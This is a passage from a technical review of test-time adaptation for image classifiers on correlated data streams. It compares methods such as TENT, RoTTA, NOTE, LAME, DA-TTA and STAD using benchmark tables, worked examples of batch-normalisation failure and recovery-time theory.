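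Such streams haven't replaced the older tests. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) cite UniTTA as progress towards realism, but their main comparison of nine methods uses one corruption at a time so that the results can be compared with earlier work.

### Video clips instead of shared labels

All these constructions use a shared class as a stand-in for closeness in time. But photographs of the same class may not look much alike if they show, for example, different dogs in different gardens, while neighbouring video frames would show the same dog in the same garden. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that similarity in category is only one kind of correlation.

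Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, argue that this difference matters. They first altered the correlated CIFAR-10-C test by filling batches with duplicated images, to imitate a video clip. Error rates rose for every adapting method:

| Method | Shared labels | Duplicated images |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| BN | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| TENT | 75.3% | 85.1% |
| CoTTA | 75.5% | 89.1% |
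| RoTTA | 27.6% | 66.8% |

BN's error rate was already so high that duplicating images made little difference. RoTTA's changed most, rising from well below the source model's to well above it. Its defences against correlated labels evidently don't protect it from near-identical images. Exact copies are an extreme case, though, since real frames vary in angle, blur and lighting.

Alhuwaider and colleagues then built the Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD) benchmark from real video. They took clips from TrackingNet, a dataset for testing object-tracking software. They cropped the object, with a small margin, from every fifth frame and resized each crop to 224×224 pixels. The series of crops of one object is called a *tracklet*. ITD has more than 220,000 images of over 23,000 objects in 21 classes.

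They trained a ResNet-18 network on half the data. Its error rate on clean test images was 9.4%. They then applied the usual corruptions at the highest severity and compared three streams:

- **Single frames, shuffled:** one frame from each tracklet, in random order.
- **Whole tracklets, shuffled:** all the frames of one object, then all the frames of another picked at random.
- **Whole tracklets, correlated:** the same, but with tracklets of the same class bunched together by a Dirichlet draw with a concentration of 0.0001.

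| Method | Single frames, shuffled | Whole tracklets, shuffled | Whole tracklets, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 62.4% | not reported | not reported |
| TENT | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT, has the lowest error rate on shuffled frames, but on whole tracklets it does no better than guessing, which would give an error rate of about 95%. RoTTA works on shuffled tracklets but not on correlated ones.

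The source model's scores on the tracklet streams are missing, but its error rate should be close to the 62.4% it had on single frames, because order doesn't affect an unadapted model. It could differ a little, since the tracklet streams use more frames from each object and their averages leave out motion blur. Compared with that estimate, RoTTA still improves on the source model when the tracklets are shuffled, but it is about 17 points worse on the correlated stream.

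These experiments give good evidence that tracklets are harder than single frames, but weaker evidence that visual similarity is the reason. Frames in a tracklet share a label, as do copies of the same CIFAR-10-C image, so both tests increase label correlation along with visual similarity. A cleaner comparison would use two streams with the same sequence of labels, one showing a single dog many times and the other showing many different dogs.

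It is also unclear how the batches are composed. The supplement describes a batch of 64 as fitting exactly one tracklet of 64 frames. But 220,000 images of 23,000 objects average fewer than ten per object, so the average tracklet would fill only about a sixth of a batch. The benchmark may repeat frames or favour long tracklets, and either would affect how correlated the stream is.

### Filling the memory in advance

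RoTTA learns from a *memory bank*, a small store of recent images that it tries to keep balanced between classes. Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected that RoTTA fails on correlated tracklets because the bank starts out empty. If the stream opens with hundreds of images of dogs, the bank has no other classes to balance them with.

Their remedy, ADVMEM, fills the bank before the stream begins, without using any training data:

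1. Generate an image of random noise and pick a class at random.
2. Adjust the pixels step by step until the model assigns the image to that class.
3. Store the image, and repeat until the bank is full.

The resulting images look like noise to a person, but the model classifies them as the chosen classes. Real images replace them over time under the method's usual rules. Alhuwaider and colleagues added ADVMEM to RoTTA and to versions of TENT and SHOT-IM that they had given the same kind of memory bank. The table gives error rates.

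| Method with memory bank | Shuffled tracklets, bank empty | Shuffled tracklets, ADVMEM | Correlated tracklets, bank empty | Correlated tracklets, ADVMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 93.8% | 78.9% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 93.4% | 48.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| RoTTA | 51.3% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |

ADVMEM cuts SHOT-IM's error rate by 44.5 points on shuffled tracklets, making SHOT-IM the best of the three methods. It helps much less on the correlated tracklets that motivated it. RoTTA improves by under four points there, and all three methods still have error rates well above the source model's roughly 62%.

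Filling the bank with real, undamaged training images lowered RoTTA's error rate on correlated tracklets by only about one point, to 78.2%. An empty bank therefore seems to be a small part of RoTTA's problem there.

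## Why do methods that win on shuffled data fail on correlated data?

A correlated stream can hold the same images as a shuffled one, so the extra errors must come from how a method combines neighbouring images. TENT combines them by normalising each image with the mean and variance of the current batch, and by adjusting the model's weights to make its predictions on that batch more confident. Both steps rely on the batch containing a fair mix of classes. If the batch contains only one class, normalising can remove the information that identifies that class, and the weight updates can push the model towards giving every image the same label.

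### What batch statistics remove

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature value f with a mean μ and a variance σ², then applies a learned scale γ and offset β. Batch-statistics adaptation (BN) takes the mean and variance from the test batch instead of from training:

μ̂ = (1/BL) Σ f

σ̂² = (1/BL) Σ (f − μ̂)²

The sums run over the B images in the batch and the L positions in each image where the network computes the feature. A batch of 64 images with an 8×8 grid of positions gives 4,096 values, but these come from only 64 images, so the extra values don't make the classes more balanced.

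As in the earlier fog example, this cancels a corruption that rescales and shifts all of a feature's values. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) note in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that this correction is exact, and that it assumes the statistics changed mainly because of an unwanted change in the inputs. A different mix of classes also changes the statistics, and the layer cancels that change just as thoroughly.

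The benefit doesn't depend on using each batch's own statistics. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), the researchers got a substantial improvement by reusing the first batch's statistics for all later batches of the same kind of shifted data. On CIFAR-10-C, increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images brought little further gain. The useful information is therefore about the corruption, which many images share, while the harm on a correlated stream comes from the classes that happen to be in the current batch.

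### A worked example

A single feature might have a mean of +2 for class A and −2 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, so its stored mean is 0 and its stored standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. It predicts A when the normalised value is above zero.

With batch statistics, the boundary between the classes falls at the batch mean. If a share q of the batch belongs to class A, that mean is 4q − 2. The table gives error rates for batches with different shares of class A. The corruption adds 3 to every value.

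| Batch | Stored statistics, clean images | Stored statistics, corrupted images | Batch statistics, clean or corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 2.3% | 42% | 2.3% |
| Three-quarters A | 2.3% | 21% | 12% |
| All A | 2.3% | Almost 0% | 50% |
| All B | 2.3% | 84% | 50% |

On the balanced batch, the new statistics undo the corruption completely. On the batch that is three-quarters A, the mean is +1, so the boundary lies one standard deviation below the centre of class A. About 16% of the A images fall on the wrong side, but almost none of the B images do, so the overall error rate is 12%. On the all-A batch, the boundary runs through the middle of the class and the model misclassifies half the images.

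The feature is as informative as before, but its value is meaningful only relative to a reference point, which the all-A batch has moved to the centre of class A. Gong and colleagues describe this as removing the images' content along with their style.

The smaller variance makes the errors worse. During training, the average B image had a normalised value of −0.89. In the all-A batch, the layer divides by 1 instead of 2.24, which spreads the values out, so about 19% of the images fall below −0.89. These A images look more like B than the average B image did in training, so the model can misclassify them with high confidence.

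Real networks have many features and layers, but they show the same pattern. Vianna and colleagues took normalisation statistics from a batch containing a single CIFAR-10 class, without changing the weights, and the model then did very badly on that class. This matches the example, in which a model using statistics from an all-A batch misclassifies half of the A images and almost none of the B images.

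Vianna and colleagues also found that the mix of classes affects later layers more than early ones. Early layers detect features such as edges, which occur in most kinds of image, whereas later layers tend to respond to particular objects. Noise and blur mainly disturb the early layers, so the statistics that most need replacing can sometimes be replaced safely.

### How entropy minimisation moves the boundary

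Weight updates can do harm even if the normalisation statistics stay fixed. Keep the same feature, but let the boundary b move, starting from 0. The model's score in favour of A is s = k(f − b), where k is a positive constant, and its probability for A is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). One step of entropy minimisation on a single image changes the boundary by

−α k s p (1 − p)

where α is the step size. If the image lies to the right of the boundary, s is positive and the boundary moves left. If the image lies to the left, the boundary moves right. Every image therefore pushes the boundary away from itself, whatever its true class. The push is strongest when the model is about 82% sure of its answer and fades as the model becomes certain.

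In a balanced batch, the pushes from the two classes cancel out. In an all-A batch nearly all of them point left, towards the place where B images will later appear:

| Position of the boundary | A images misclassified | B images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| −1 | 0.1% | 16% |
| −2 | Almost 0% | 50% |
| −3 | Almost 0% | 84% |

If the stream switches to class B while the boundary is still to the right of −2, most B images lie on the correct side and push the boundary back to the right. Once the boundary has passed −2, most B images lie on A's side and push it further left, so the model makes more mistakes as more B images arrive.

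Boudiaf and colleagues drew this process in 2022 with red and green points. Two batches of red points push the boundary past where the green points lie, so when green points arrive in the third batch, the model labels them red.

In TENT, the learned offset β can shift the boundary in this way, and the batch statistics also cause errors. In an all-A batch, normalising with those statistics puts about half of the images on B's side of the boundary, and minimising entropy then makes the model more confident in those wrong answers.

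### Why the failure is silent

Users without labels can't measure accuracy, but they can monitor entropy, the quantity that TENT minimises. Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether users could detect failure this way. They grouped images by class and minimised entropy as the batches arrived, using three learning rates. Entropy fell as intended, and its curves showed no clear sign of trouble, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three rates.

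The two-class example shows why entropy is a poor measure of whether adaptation is working. During a long run of A images, the model becomes more confident and more accurate. It also gets worse at recognizing B, but this has no visible effect until B images arrive, and by then the model may label them A with high confidence. The example suggests that one learning rate was safe because its steps were small enough for a run of one class to end before the boundary had moved too far to recover.

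Choosing a safe rate in advance is difficult. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned TENT on each of 12 test scenarios and applied those settings to all the others. Accuracy fell as much as 66 points below that of the unadapted model. Momentum, which makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, also sharply reduced accuracy on correlated streams. It can keep moving the boundary in the same direction after the class has changed.

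Monitoring can detect some failures, including complete collapse, in which the model gives every image the same label. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that a collapsed model has abnormally low entropy. Their method, SAR, restores the original weights when a running average of entropy drops below a small threshold, although entropy that low is a sign that the model has already collapsed. They also found that the gradients, which set the size of the weight updates, grew suddenly as the collapse began and then shrank almost to zero.

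*Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension of that work, looks for earlier signs in the model's features. One measure, *inequity*, takes the average feature vector of a batch and asks the model to classify it:

I = log C − H(p̄)

Here C is the number of classes and H(p̄) is the entropy of the model's prediction for the batch average. If the model treats the classes evenly, the average of a mixed batch should resemble none of them, and the inequity I should be close to 0. With 1,000 classes, inequity can rise to 6.9. On heavily corrupted images, it grew faster and faster early in adaptation, before the model collapsed. A second measure, the correlation between different features, stayed stable while accuracy was improving, then rose sharply.

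These measurements came from shuffled images. On a one-class batch, even a model that works well should assign the average to that class, so high inequity may not indicate a problem. When *Adapt in the Wild* uses the measure to guide adaptation, it therefore combines the current images with stored averages for the classes missing from the batch.

### Damage that ends with the batch and damage that lasts

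The statistics of one batch don't affect later batches. In the worked example, a balanced batch that follows a hundred all-A batches still has an error rate of 2.3%. But weight changes persist, so if the same hundred batches had moved the boundary to −4, the balanced batch would have an error rate of 49%.

TENT is BN plus weight updates, so comparing the two on the same stream shows roughly how much damage comes from BN's statistics and how much from the updates. On Gong and colleagues' correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, BN alone causes almost all of the damage. On rainy road scenes in their recorded order, it accounts for 23 of the 27 points that TENT adds to the source model's error rate. On the HARTH activity recordings, BN raises the error rate from 62.6% to 68.6%, but TENT's is only 64.1%, so the weight updates reversed most of the damage from the statistics.

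Poor statistics do damage immediately, but damage to the weights builds up over many updates, and these streams are too short for much of it to accumulate. With 10,000 images and batches of 64, TENT makes only about 157 updates for each corruption on CIFAR-10-C. On Yuan and colleagues' longer stream, TENT's error rate kept climbing while BN's did not.

MEMO, an older method, makes several altered copies of each image, adjusts the weights so that the average prediction over the copies becomes more confident, and then restores the original weights. Niu and colleagues ran it on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, a network without batch normalisation. Its accuracy was 39.1% when the images came in class order, when they came one at a time, and when all 15 corruptions were mixed together, compared with 29.9% for the unadapted model. MEMO also minimises entropy, so that objective is not enough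 to cause a collapse unless the updates accumulate.

However, comparing BN with TENT can't show what TENT's weight updates would do on their own, because TENT learns from features that the batch statistics have already distorted. Networks whose normalisation doesn't depend on the rest of the batch provide a cleaner test.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Group normalisation, like layer normalisation, works within a single image, but it computes a separate mean and variance for each group of features. With either type, the order of the images can matter only through the weight updates.

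Niu and colleagues compared three networks on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the images in class order. The figures are accuracies averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Network | Source model | TENT | Corruptions on which TENT helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0 of 15 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 22.0% | 4 of 15 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.3% | 12 of 15 |

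With the vision transformer, TENT gains an average of 17 points on a stream where the batch-normalised network's accuracy collapses. Methods that reset after every image, such as MEMO, can't accumulate gains this way, so accumulated updates have benefits as well as risks. Despite the average gain, TENT lowers accuracy on three corruptions, from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise, from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost. Low initial accuracy doesn't fully explain these drops, because TENT raises accuracy on Gaussian noise from 9.4% to 32.7%.

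Niu and colleagues found that the group-normalised network also collapsed on shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise, though not at medium severity, so class order isn't its main problem. The batch-normalised network adapted well to the same severe noise when the images were shuffled. Replacing batch normalisation therefore removes one cause of failure on correlated streams but leaves the model exposed to another, which depends more on how badly the images are damaged.

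We can't credit layer normalisation alone for the transformer's success, because the three networks differ in other ways too. The transformer also doesn't always succeed. In 2022, Boudiaf and colleagues found that TENT lowered a vision transformer's average accuracy from 67.7% to 54.0% over seven tests, three of them with correlated images. They had chosen TENT's settings on a ResNet-50 and kept them for every network, which may explain why their result was so much worse.

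### What the theory of recovery time proves

Zhou and colleagues, whose 2026 formula converts a correlated batch into a smaller independent one, also asked how long adaptation must take. They define *recovery complexity* as the number of steps after a shift before a model reaches a target level of performance and stays there with high probability. The target is relative to the best model that the unlabelled loss could select near the original weights, so a model can recover in this sense without regaining its original accuracy.

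The proofs assume that reducing the unlabelled loss, such as entropy, also tends to reduce the true loss. If ∇ψ and ∇ℓ are the gradients of the unlabelled and true losses, the assumption is

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ a ‖∇ℓ‖² − z

where a measures how well the two losses agree and z allows for some systematic disagreement. When z is 0, the number of steps needed is at least proportional to

C / (B a² E)

Here B is the batch size, E is the permitted excess loss, and C is the correlation factor, which is 1 for independent images. This lower bound applies to any method that learns only from noisy gradients of the unlabelled loss, so it doesn't cover LAME, which uses no gradients.

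Zhou and colleagues also prove that a simple method, which predicts on each batch and then takes one gradient step, needs at most a number of steps proportional to

(C / (B a² E)) × log((D + E) / E)

where D is the size of the shift. Correlation and shift therefore have very different effects. If E is 0.1, raising D from 1 to 10 less than doubles this bound. Raising the correlation parameter ϱ from 0 to 0.81 multiplies it by 37. If z is too large for the chosen target, the upper bound no longer holds.

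The time lost adds up over a stream with several shifts. If each recovery takes at most τ steps, the share of steps on which the model misses its target is at most

r + (K + 1) τ / T

where r is the permitted failure rate after recovery, K is the number of shifts and T is the length of the stream. With four shifts in 1,000 batches and r at 5%, increasing τ from 10 to 50 raises this limit from 10% to 30%.

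Simulations of a one-parameter model support part of the theory. With a batch size of 16, doubling a from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 steps to 19, close to the predicted factor of four. The simulations varied the agreement and the batch size but not the correlation, so they don't test C.

The theory also leaves out much of what goes wrong on one-class batches. It assumes that the loss on each image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, which excludes the effect of batch statistics. And it treats correlation as extra noise around a gradient that is right on average, whereas a long run of one class pushes the decision boundary steadily in one direction. Under these assumptions, correlation delays recovery but doesn't cause collapse.

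Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that collapse happens where the assumption about agreement breaks down. They measured the agreement between the entropy gradient and the true gradient while running TENT on ImageNet-C, using Dirichlet streams in which a smaller concentration means stronger correlation:

| Concentration | Measured agreement | Change in accuracy | Corruptions on which TENT helped |
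|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 points | 15 of 15 |
| 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 points | 12 of 15 |
| 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 points | 0 of 15 |

Within this data set, agreement and accuracy fall together, and TENT fails on every corruption once the agreement turns negative. Across data sets, though, the size of the agreement is a poor predictor of how much TENT gains. TENT gained 23 points on shuffled CIFAR-10-C, where the agreement was only 0.066, and 14 points on CIFAR-100-C, where it was 0.705.

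The table also doesn't prove that misdirected weight updates caused the loss, because TENT replaces the normalisation statistics too. When Gong and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C by class, replacing the statistics alone (BN) raised the error rate from the source model's 86.1% to 96.9%, the same rate as TENT.

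## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Several methods stay accurate when neighbouring images share a class, but each has a drawback. Some need a specially trained network or a record of the training data, and others run many times slower than the source model. The methods that benefit most from class order usually gain nothing, or lose a little accuracy, when the images are shuffled.

### NOTE: a new layer and a balanced memory

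Gong and colleagues designed NOTE to avoid the distorted statistics and one-sided weight updates that a one-class batch causes. It normalises each image separately and learns from a small memory of past images instead of the current batch.

The first part is a layer called instance-aware batch normalisation (IABN), which starts from the mean μ and standard deviation σ stored during training. For each feature, it also computes the image's own mean m over the L positions in that image. If the image resembled the training data, and the L values were independent, m would typically lie within about σ/√L of μ. IABN ignores gaps of up to four times that size and corrects only for the excess:

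μ_used = μ + ψ(m − μ; 4σ/√L)

Here ψ(x; λ) is x − λ if x is above λ, x + λ if x is below −λ, and 0 in between. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 2 and L is 64, so the allowance is 1. If an image has a mean of 10.6, the layer normalises it with 10, as in training. If fog raises the image's mean to 13, the layer uses 12. It treats the variance the same way.

Without the allowance, the layer would be instance normalisation, which removes every difference in average level between images, including those that help identify the class. On correlated CIFAR-100-C, replacing IABN with instance normalisation raised NOTE's error rate from 47.0% to 52.5%.

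The second part is a memory of 64 images, which NOTE keeps balanced using the model's own predictions:

1. While the memory has room, every new image goes in.
2. Once the memory is full, an image whose predicted class is not the most common one there replaces a random image of the most common class.
3. An image whose predicted class is already the most common gets in with probability m/n, and replaces a random image of its own class. Here m is the number of images of that class in the memory and n is the number seen so far.

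If the memory holds ten cat images and 200 have appeared in the stream, the next one has a 5% chance of being stored. After every 64 images, NOTE moves its stored statistics 1% of the way towards those of the memory and updates the scales and offsets with one entropy-minimising step.

Gong and colleagues tested the parts separately, and the table gives the error rates. "Plain memory" uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of all the images so far, regardless of predicted class.

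| Version | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| IABN only | 24.6% | 24.6% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Balanced memory, ordinary layers | 27.5% | 25.8% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| IABN and plain memory | 20.5% | 20.7% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| IABN and balanced memory (NOTE) | 21.1% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 46.4% |

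IABN alone lowers the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 24.6%, more than four-fifths of NOTE's total improvement, without learning anything from the stream. Gong and colleagues add the layer before training, so a network with IABN is a different source model. Adaptation lowers that model's error rate by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.5 points on CIFAR-100-C.

Even without IABN, the balanced memory lowers the error rate on correlated CIFAR-10-C by almost 15 percentage points. The memory and IABN fix many of the same mistakes, so their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

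Balancing the memory by class matters less. Plain reservoir sampling does about one point worse on CIFAR-100-C and just as well on CIFAR-10-C, where the 0.6-point gap is within the variation between runs. Reservoir sampling probably works because these streams are balanced over their full length, so a random sample of the past is roughly balanced too. A stream dominated by one class throughout would be a harder test.

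NOTE also had a lower average error rate than the source model on all three naturally ordered data sets:

| Data set | Source model | NOTE |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (rainy road scenes) | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| HARTH (body sensors) | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| ExtraSensory (phone sensors) | 50.2% | 45.4% |

The difference on KITTI is smaller than the variation between runs, and IABN may again account for part of the gains. On ImageNet-C sorted by class, NOTE's error rate was 80.6%, lower than the source model's 86.1% but ten points higher than on shuffled images. NOTE's memory holds 64 images, so it can represent at most 64 of the 1,000 classes at a time.

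NOTE's main drawback is that it requires retraining. Someone who downloads a trained model can use NOTE's memory but can't use IABN as Gong and colleagues did. However, NOTE can classify a single image in one pass, without waiting for a batch.

### RoTTA: favouring recent and confident images

Yuan and colleagues built RoTTA for models with ordinary batch normalisation, and for streams in which the corruption changes as well as the class. NOTE adapts slowly when the corruption changes. Its memory approximates a random sample of all past images, so near the end of the tenth corruption in a stream, only about six images in such a sample would come from the current corruption. Its normalisation statistics also take 69 updates, or about 4,400 images, to move halfway to a new value. RoTTA moves its statistics 5% of the way to the new value at each update, so they get halfway in 14 updates, or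 about 900 images.

RoTTA also has a memory of 64 images, divided equally between the predicted classes. When a class has used up its share, RoTTA gives each of its images a score:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(−a/64)) + u / log C

Here a is the image's age, measured by the number of images that have arrived since, u is the entropy of its prediction, and C is the number of classes. A new image replaces the highest-scoring one only if the new image's score is lower. The age term rises from 0.5 toward 1, while the uncertainty term ranges from 0 to 1.

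An old image can therefore outlast a newer one. Suppose an image arrived 640 images ago and has 5% of the maximum entropy, which gives it a score of 1.05. A new image with 60% of the maximum entropy scores 1.10, so RoTTA discards the new one. To limit the influence of old images that stay, RoTTA also weights each image's training loss by

e^(−a/64) / (1 + e^(−a/64))

This weight is 0.5 for a new image, 0.27 after 64 images and practically zero after 640.

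RoTTA trains a student copy of the model to match a teacher copy's predictions, instead of minimising entropy. The student receives heavily altered versions of the stored images, and the teacher receives lightly altered ones. The teacher's parameters then move 0.1% of the way towards the student's. Only the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers change, and users see the teacher's predictions.

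Yuan and colleagues replaced one part at a time on their stream of changing corruptions. The figures are error rates.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| With the current batch's statistics | 75.4% | 51.3% |
| Without the memory | 47.1% | 46.3% |
| With entropy minimisation instead of the teacher and student | 78.2% | 95.0% |

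Removing any one part eliminates the benefit. The last row is the most informative because that version still has the balanced memory and the running statistics. Balanced data therefore doesn't make entropy minimisation safe on a long stream. NOTE, which also minimises entropy on a balanced memory, collapsed on the same CIFAR-100-C stream.

RoTTA needs a second copy of the model, altered versions of every stored image, and regular weight updates. Its memory is also small for problems with many classes. With 100 classes and room for 64 images, each class's share is less than one image, so the memory never holds two images with the same predicted class. RoTTA can still do worse than the source model when neighbouring images show the same object, as the video tests showed.

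TRIBE, a method from 2023, rebalances the statistics directly by keeping a separate mean and variance for each predicted class and weighting the classes equally when it combines them. In the earlier two-class example, a batch that was three-quarters A had a mean of +1, which put the boundary in the wrong place. The class means were +2 and −2, and their unweighted average is 0, where the boundary belongs. The correction depends on most of the predicted classes being right.

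### LAME: correcting only the outputs

LAME leaves the model alone and revises its answers for one batch at a time. Let qᵢ be the model's probabilities for image i, zᵢ the revised probabilities, and wᵢⱼ a measure of how similar the features of images i and j are. Boudiaf and colleagues choose the revised probabilities that minimise

Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ · zⱼ

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the revised answers move away from the model's original ones. The second rewards similar images for having similar answers. To find the minimum, LAME repeats one update until the answers settle:

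zᵢₖ ← qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ), rescaled so that the classes add up to 1

Suppose the model gives an image a 45% chance of showing a bus and a 55% chance of showing a truck. Its three nearest neighbours each have a 90% chance of showing a bus and a similarity of 1 to the image. The update multiplies the bus probability by e^2.7 and the truck probability by e^0.3. After rescaling, the image has a 90% chance of showing a bus.

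This helps if the neighbours really are buses, as they usually are in a batch sorted by class. But in a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, most images are the only one of their class, so their nearest neighbours are likely to be misleading.

Boudiaf and colleagues' results match this explanation. They chose LAME's settings on one group of tests and kept them for seven others. LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on the three correlated tests. Two of these used real video. On the third, which grouped new photographs of ImageNet classes by label, accuracy rose by 15 points. On shuffled, class-balanced images, LAME gave no benefit and at worst lowered accuracy by about half a point.

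With the same settings, LAME also raised average accuracy on the seven tests by 3.5 to 4.2 points across five networks, from a small ResNet-18 to a vision transformer, whereas TENT lowered it for all five. LAME used about half the time and memory of methods that update weights, because it needs only one pass through the network and no gradients.

LAME has two limits that follow from its design. It can't improve the prediction for a single image, and in Schirmer and colleagues' tests with one image per batch, its accuracy was within 0.01 points of the source model's. It also needs a source model that is right fairly often, since it spreads wrong answers as readily as correct ones. On Yuan and colleagues' correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, LAME cut the error rate on brightened images from 9.3% to 5.4%, but raised it on images with Gaussian noise from 72.3% to 73.2%.

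### NOTE, RoTTA and LAME under one protocol

Each of these methods did well in its own paper, but the papers used different networks and streams. *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) ran all three in the same code, starting from the same downloaded models, and added its own method, DA-TTA.

DA-TTA uses a record of the training data. Before deployment, the developer computes the average mean m_S and variance v_S of each feature over the training images. During use, the method adjusts the scales and offsets of the batch-normalisation layers to bring the features of the test images, with mean m_T and variance v_T, back towards that record. It does this by minimising

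|m_T − m_S| + |v_T − v_S|

averaged over the features. It adds an entropy term for images on which the model is already confident.

A one-class batch still shifts the features in the wrong direction, because the record describes all the classes together. But the damage should be smaller than with BN, because DA-TTA adjusts gradually instead of forcing every batch to match, and every batch has the same target.

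The table gives error rates on correlated streams with one corruption at a time.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| BN | 75.7% | 55.3% | 95.8% |
| MEMO | 34.4% | 39.3% | 75.2% |
| LAME | 30.7% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| NOTE | 29.4% | 54.5% | 88.9% |
| RoTTA | 27.6% | 43.5% | 71.0% |
| DA-TTA | 24.3% | 31.6% | 64.8% |

DA-TTA has the lowest error rate on all three image sets, though its designers ran the comparison. Without the entropy term, its error rates rise to 28.1%, 35.8% and 70.1%. It then does slightly worse than RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C but still has the lowest error rate on the other two.

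RoTTA and MEMO are the only other methods that beat the source model on all three sets. MEMO beats RoTTA on CIFAR-100-C, although it carries nothing forward from one image to the next. NOTE does worse than the source model on two of the three sets. The most likely reason is that every method had to start from a model trained without IABN, so NOTE ran without the part that gives it most of its benefit on CIFAR-10-C.

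LAME's error rate of 68.3% on CIFAR-100-C is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Yuan and colleagues reported 40.5% for LAME, using the same type of network, the same δ of 0.1 and a source model with an almost identical error rate. Their corruptions changed during the stream, but that can't explain the gap, because LAME treats each batch separately. BN's error rates in the two studies differ by only about two points, which suggests that the streams were similarly correlated. The gap may therefore come from LAME's settings or from how the two teams implemented it.

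LAME also did badly on a correlated stream of images from ImageNet-R, a set of images in unusual styles. Its error rate was 84.8%, compared with 63.8% for the source model, 61.5% for RoTTA and 58.5% for DA-TTA. LAME doesn't change the model's weights, so its mistakes can't build up, but it can still make predictions within a batch much worse.

RoTTA did well on ImageNet-C, but not when Wang, Chi and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions as one stream of 750,000 images. Its error rate rose from 71.0% to 84.2%, two points higher than the source model's. DA-TTA's rose only to 68.6%, partly because a detector resets the model when the features suddenly change.

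### STAD: following each class as it moves

STAD is meant for slow drift, such as changing fashions in school portraits. It assumes that the features of each class form a cluster that moves gradually. It replaces the model's last layer with prototypes, one typical direction per class, and moves them as new batches arrive.

The standard version first scales every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. For each batch, it then does the following:

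1. It divides each image between the classes. Image n, with feature vector hₙ, goes to class k in proportion to πₖ exp(κₑ wₖ · hₙ), where wₖ is the class's prototype and πₖ is the estimated share of that class in the batch.
2. It moves each prototype towards the images assigned to it:

   new wₖ ∝ κₜ (old wₖ) + κₑ Σₙ λₙₖ hₙ

   where λₙₖ is the fraction of image n assigned to class k.
3. It re-estimates the class shares, and labels each image according to the nearest prototype.

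STAD revisits the last three batches when it makes these estimates. The constant κₜ controls how firmly a prototype stays in place, and κₑ controls how tightly the images are expected to cluster around it. If κₜ is 1,000 and κₑ is 100, the old prototype counts for up to ten images. A class with no images in the batch keeps its old prototype, so a long run of portraits of girls needn't damage the prototype for boys.

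Schirmer and colleagues compared the three methods that adapt the classifier on mixed and class-ordered images. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the source model, in percentage points.

| Method | Yearbook, mixed | Yearbook, ordered | EVIS, mixed | EVIS, ordered | FMoW-Time, mixed | FMoW-Time, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
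| LAME | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.1 | +12.8 | −0.6 | +14.1 |
| STAD | +4.2 | +3.2 | +0.1 | +5.5 | −0.1 | +17.3 |

On the portraits, STAD gains about as much however the images are arranged, as we would expect if it tracks real drift. On the satellite images, it gains nothing when the classes are mixed and 17.3 points when they are in order. The years are the same in both tests, so the gain must come from the class order. T3A also uses prototypes, but its scores hardly depend on the order.

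Schirmer and colleagues tested whether modelling how prototypes move over time matters by removing the link between each prototype and its predecessor. The figures are accuracies.

| Version | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the link | 85.50% | 86.25% | 76.99% |
| Without the link | 61.03% | 68.87% | 73.57% |

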